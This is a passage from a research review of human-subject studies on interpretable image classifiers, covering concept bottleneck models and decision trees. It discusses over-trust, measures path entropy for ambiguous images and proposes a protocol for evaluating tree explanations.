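People may also fail to object when an explanation reveals a bad reason. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated classifier's verdicts on whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each verdict came with five other images as an explanation, and these shared any feature that the classifier relied on. People rated the classifier about equally when the background stayed the same across the images (55.0 out of 100) and when it varied (53.6), even though they had been warned in the instructions that too much similarity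 could mean the classifier would fail on other images. A reader who finds a green leaf in a ProtoTree node may likewise see nothing wrong with it.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, though their model used a weighted sum instead of a tree. They asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart in ten photographs, eight of which the model classified correctly.

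| What people saw besides the photograph | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 74% |
| The predicted species | 79% | 85% |
| The species and six concepts | 82% | 90% |
| The species and six concepts they could change | 83% | 89% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the predicted species. Anyone who always copied the model's prediction would have scored 80%.

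The concepts seem to have helped mainly when the model was right. On images the model got wrong, people without help were right roughly 69% of the time, and people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right roughly 50% of the time (both calculated from rounded figures). Each person saw only two such images, and the study found no significant differences on them, so this is weak evidence of over-trust.

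In the group that could change the concepts and see the prediction update, 35% of people never did so. The rest were 86% accurate, significantly more accurate than people who saw only the species. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is only because the more motivated people chose to interact, since the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel study with emails. But the comparison is unfair, because they removed the less engaged people from this group and not from the others. People also changed only about a third of the concepts that the model had got wrong, even though the researchers had checked that all six concepts were visible in every photograph.

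Even experts can trust a model too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who didn't change any concepts followed the model 81% of the time, 11 percentage points above its accuracy. Experts who did make changes had agreed with its initial predictions only 66% of the time, 4 points below its accuracy.

The most encouraging result comes from *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which turns a network's features into on/off tests, much as ERIC does with filters, and shows people an image region that switches a test off when blurred. Participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the network's answers on new images without them. In a bias-detection task with huskies and wolves, they reached 91.0% accuracy in the last session, against 70.3% for people who had never seen explanations. The gain was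 smaller for otters and beavers. In a task about understanding the network's failures, with two kinds of fox, none of the methods tested was better than no explanation, so it is apparently easier to learn how a model generally behaves than when it will fail.

Other studies do not address these questions. *ConEx* (2026), for example, asked 58 people whether they could recognise and describe concepts, and *FaCT* (2025) had people judge whether concepts looked interpretable. A concept can do well on such tests without helping anyone notice a mistake.

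### Finding ambiguous images without a survey

One use of a tree depends neither on readers' reactions nor on the names of the nodes. Wan and colleagues use uneven certainty along a path to find images that could reasonably have more than one label. For each node $i$ on the path, they compute the entropy $H_i$ of the branch probabilities, which is high when the node is undecided. The *path entropy* is the gap between the least and the most certain node:

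$$\max_i H_i - \min_i H_i$$

Suppose an image shows a dog and a cat. The nodes for "animal" and "mammal" each give one branch a probability of 98%, for an entropy of 0.14 bits, while the node that separates dog from cat gives each branch 50%, for an entropy of 1 bit. The path entropy is the difference, 0.86 bits. A blurry image that gets 60% at every node has a path entropy of 0, although every decision is uncertain. A high path entropy therefore identifies images that are clear except for one choice.

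The evidence that the tree can find ambiguous images comes from a single figure. Wan and colleagues trained models on TinyImageNet and used them to rank ImageNet's validation images. About half of the top-ranked images shown for the tree contain several objects that could each justify a label. The figure also shows the images for which an ordinary ResNet18's predictions were most evenly split between two classes. Half of those belong to classes the ResNet18 had trained on and contain nothing ambiguous.

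They judged these images themselves and don't report how many ambiguous images the measure missed. Many of the ImageNet images also showed things outside TinyImageNet's classes, and a node's decision may be uncertain for that reason alone. The idea is plausible and easy to try, but it needs a proper test. People could label several hundred images as ambiguous or not, without knowing the scores, to show whether path entropy finds more of the ambiguous ones than the ordinary network's uncertainty does.

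### A short protocol

Someone planning a study of a tree could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the comparison groups.** Assign people at random to see the model's answer alone, the answer with its tree path, or the answer with a path whose node names are shuffled. If shuffled names convince people just as well, the real ones are persuading rather than informing. A control of this kind can also reveal harm. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's answers. If the tree is meant to support decisions, add a group without any help.
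2. **Make about half of the predictions wrong.** If the model is right 80% of the time, people can score 80% by always agreeing. Include errors from different depths of the tree.
3. **Hide the class names.** Use codes for the classes, and choose classes that most participants can't identify on sight, such as similar bird species. If this also hides the tree's last decision, count errors at that decision separately, because no one could have spotted them.
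4. **Work out the guessing rate in advance.** Require one answer per question and record confidence separately. With three options and 600 independent answers, anything from about 177 to 223 correct is compatible with guessing. Several answers from the same person are not independent, so the real range is wider.
5. **Report right and wrong predictions separately.** Give the share of each that people believed, and keep everyone who passed the attention checks in the main analysis, including people who ignored the tree.
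6. **Ask for opinions last.** *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts an explanation as misleading if a person finds it helpful but misjudges whether the prediction is correct. Reporting that share alongside the preferences shows how much of the tree's popularity comes from explanations that led people astray.
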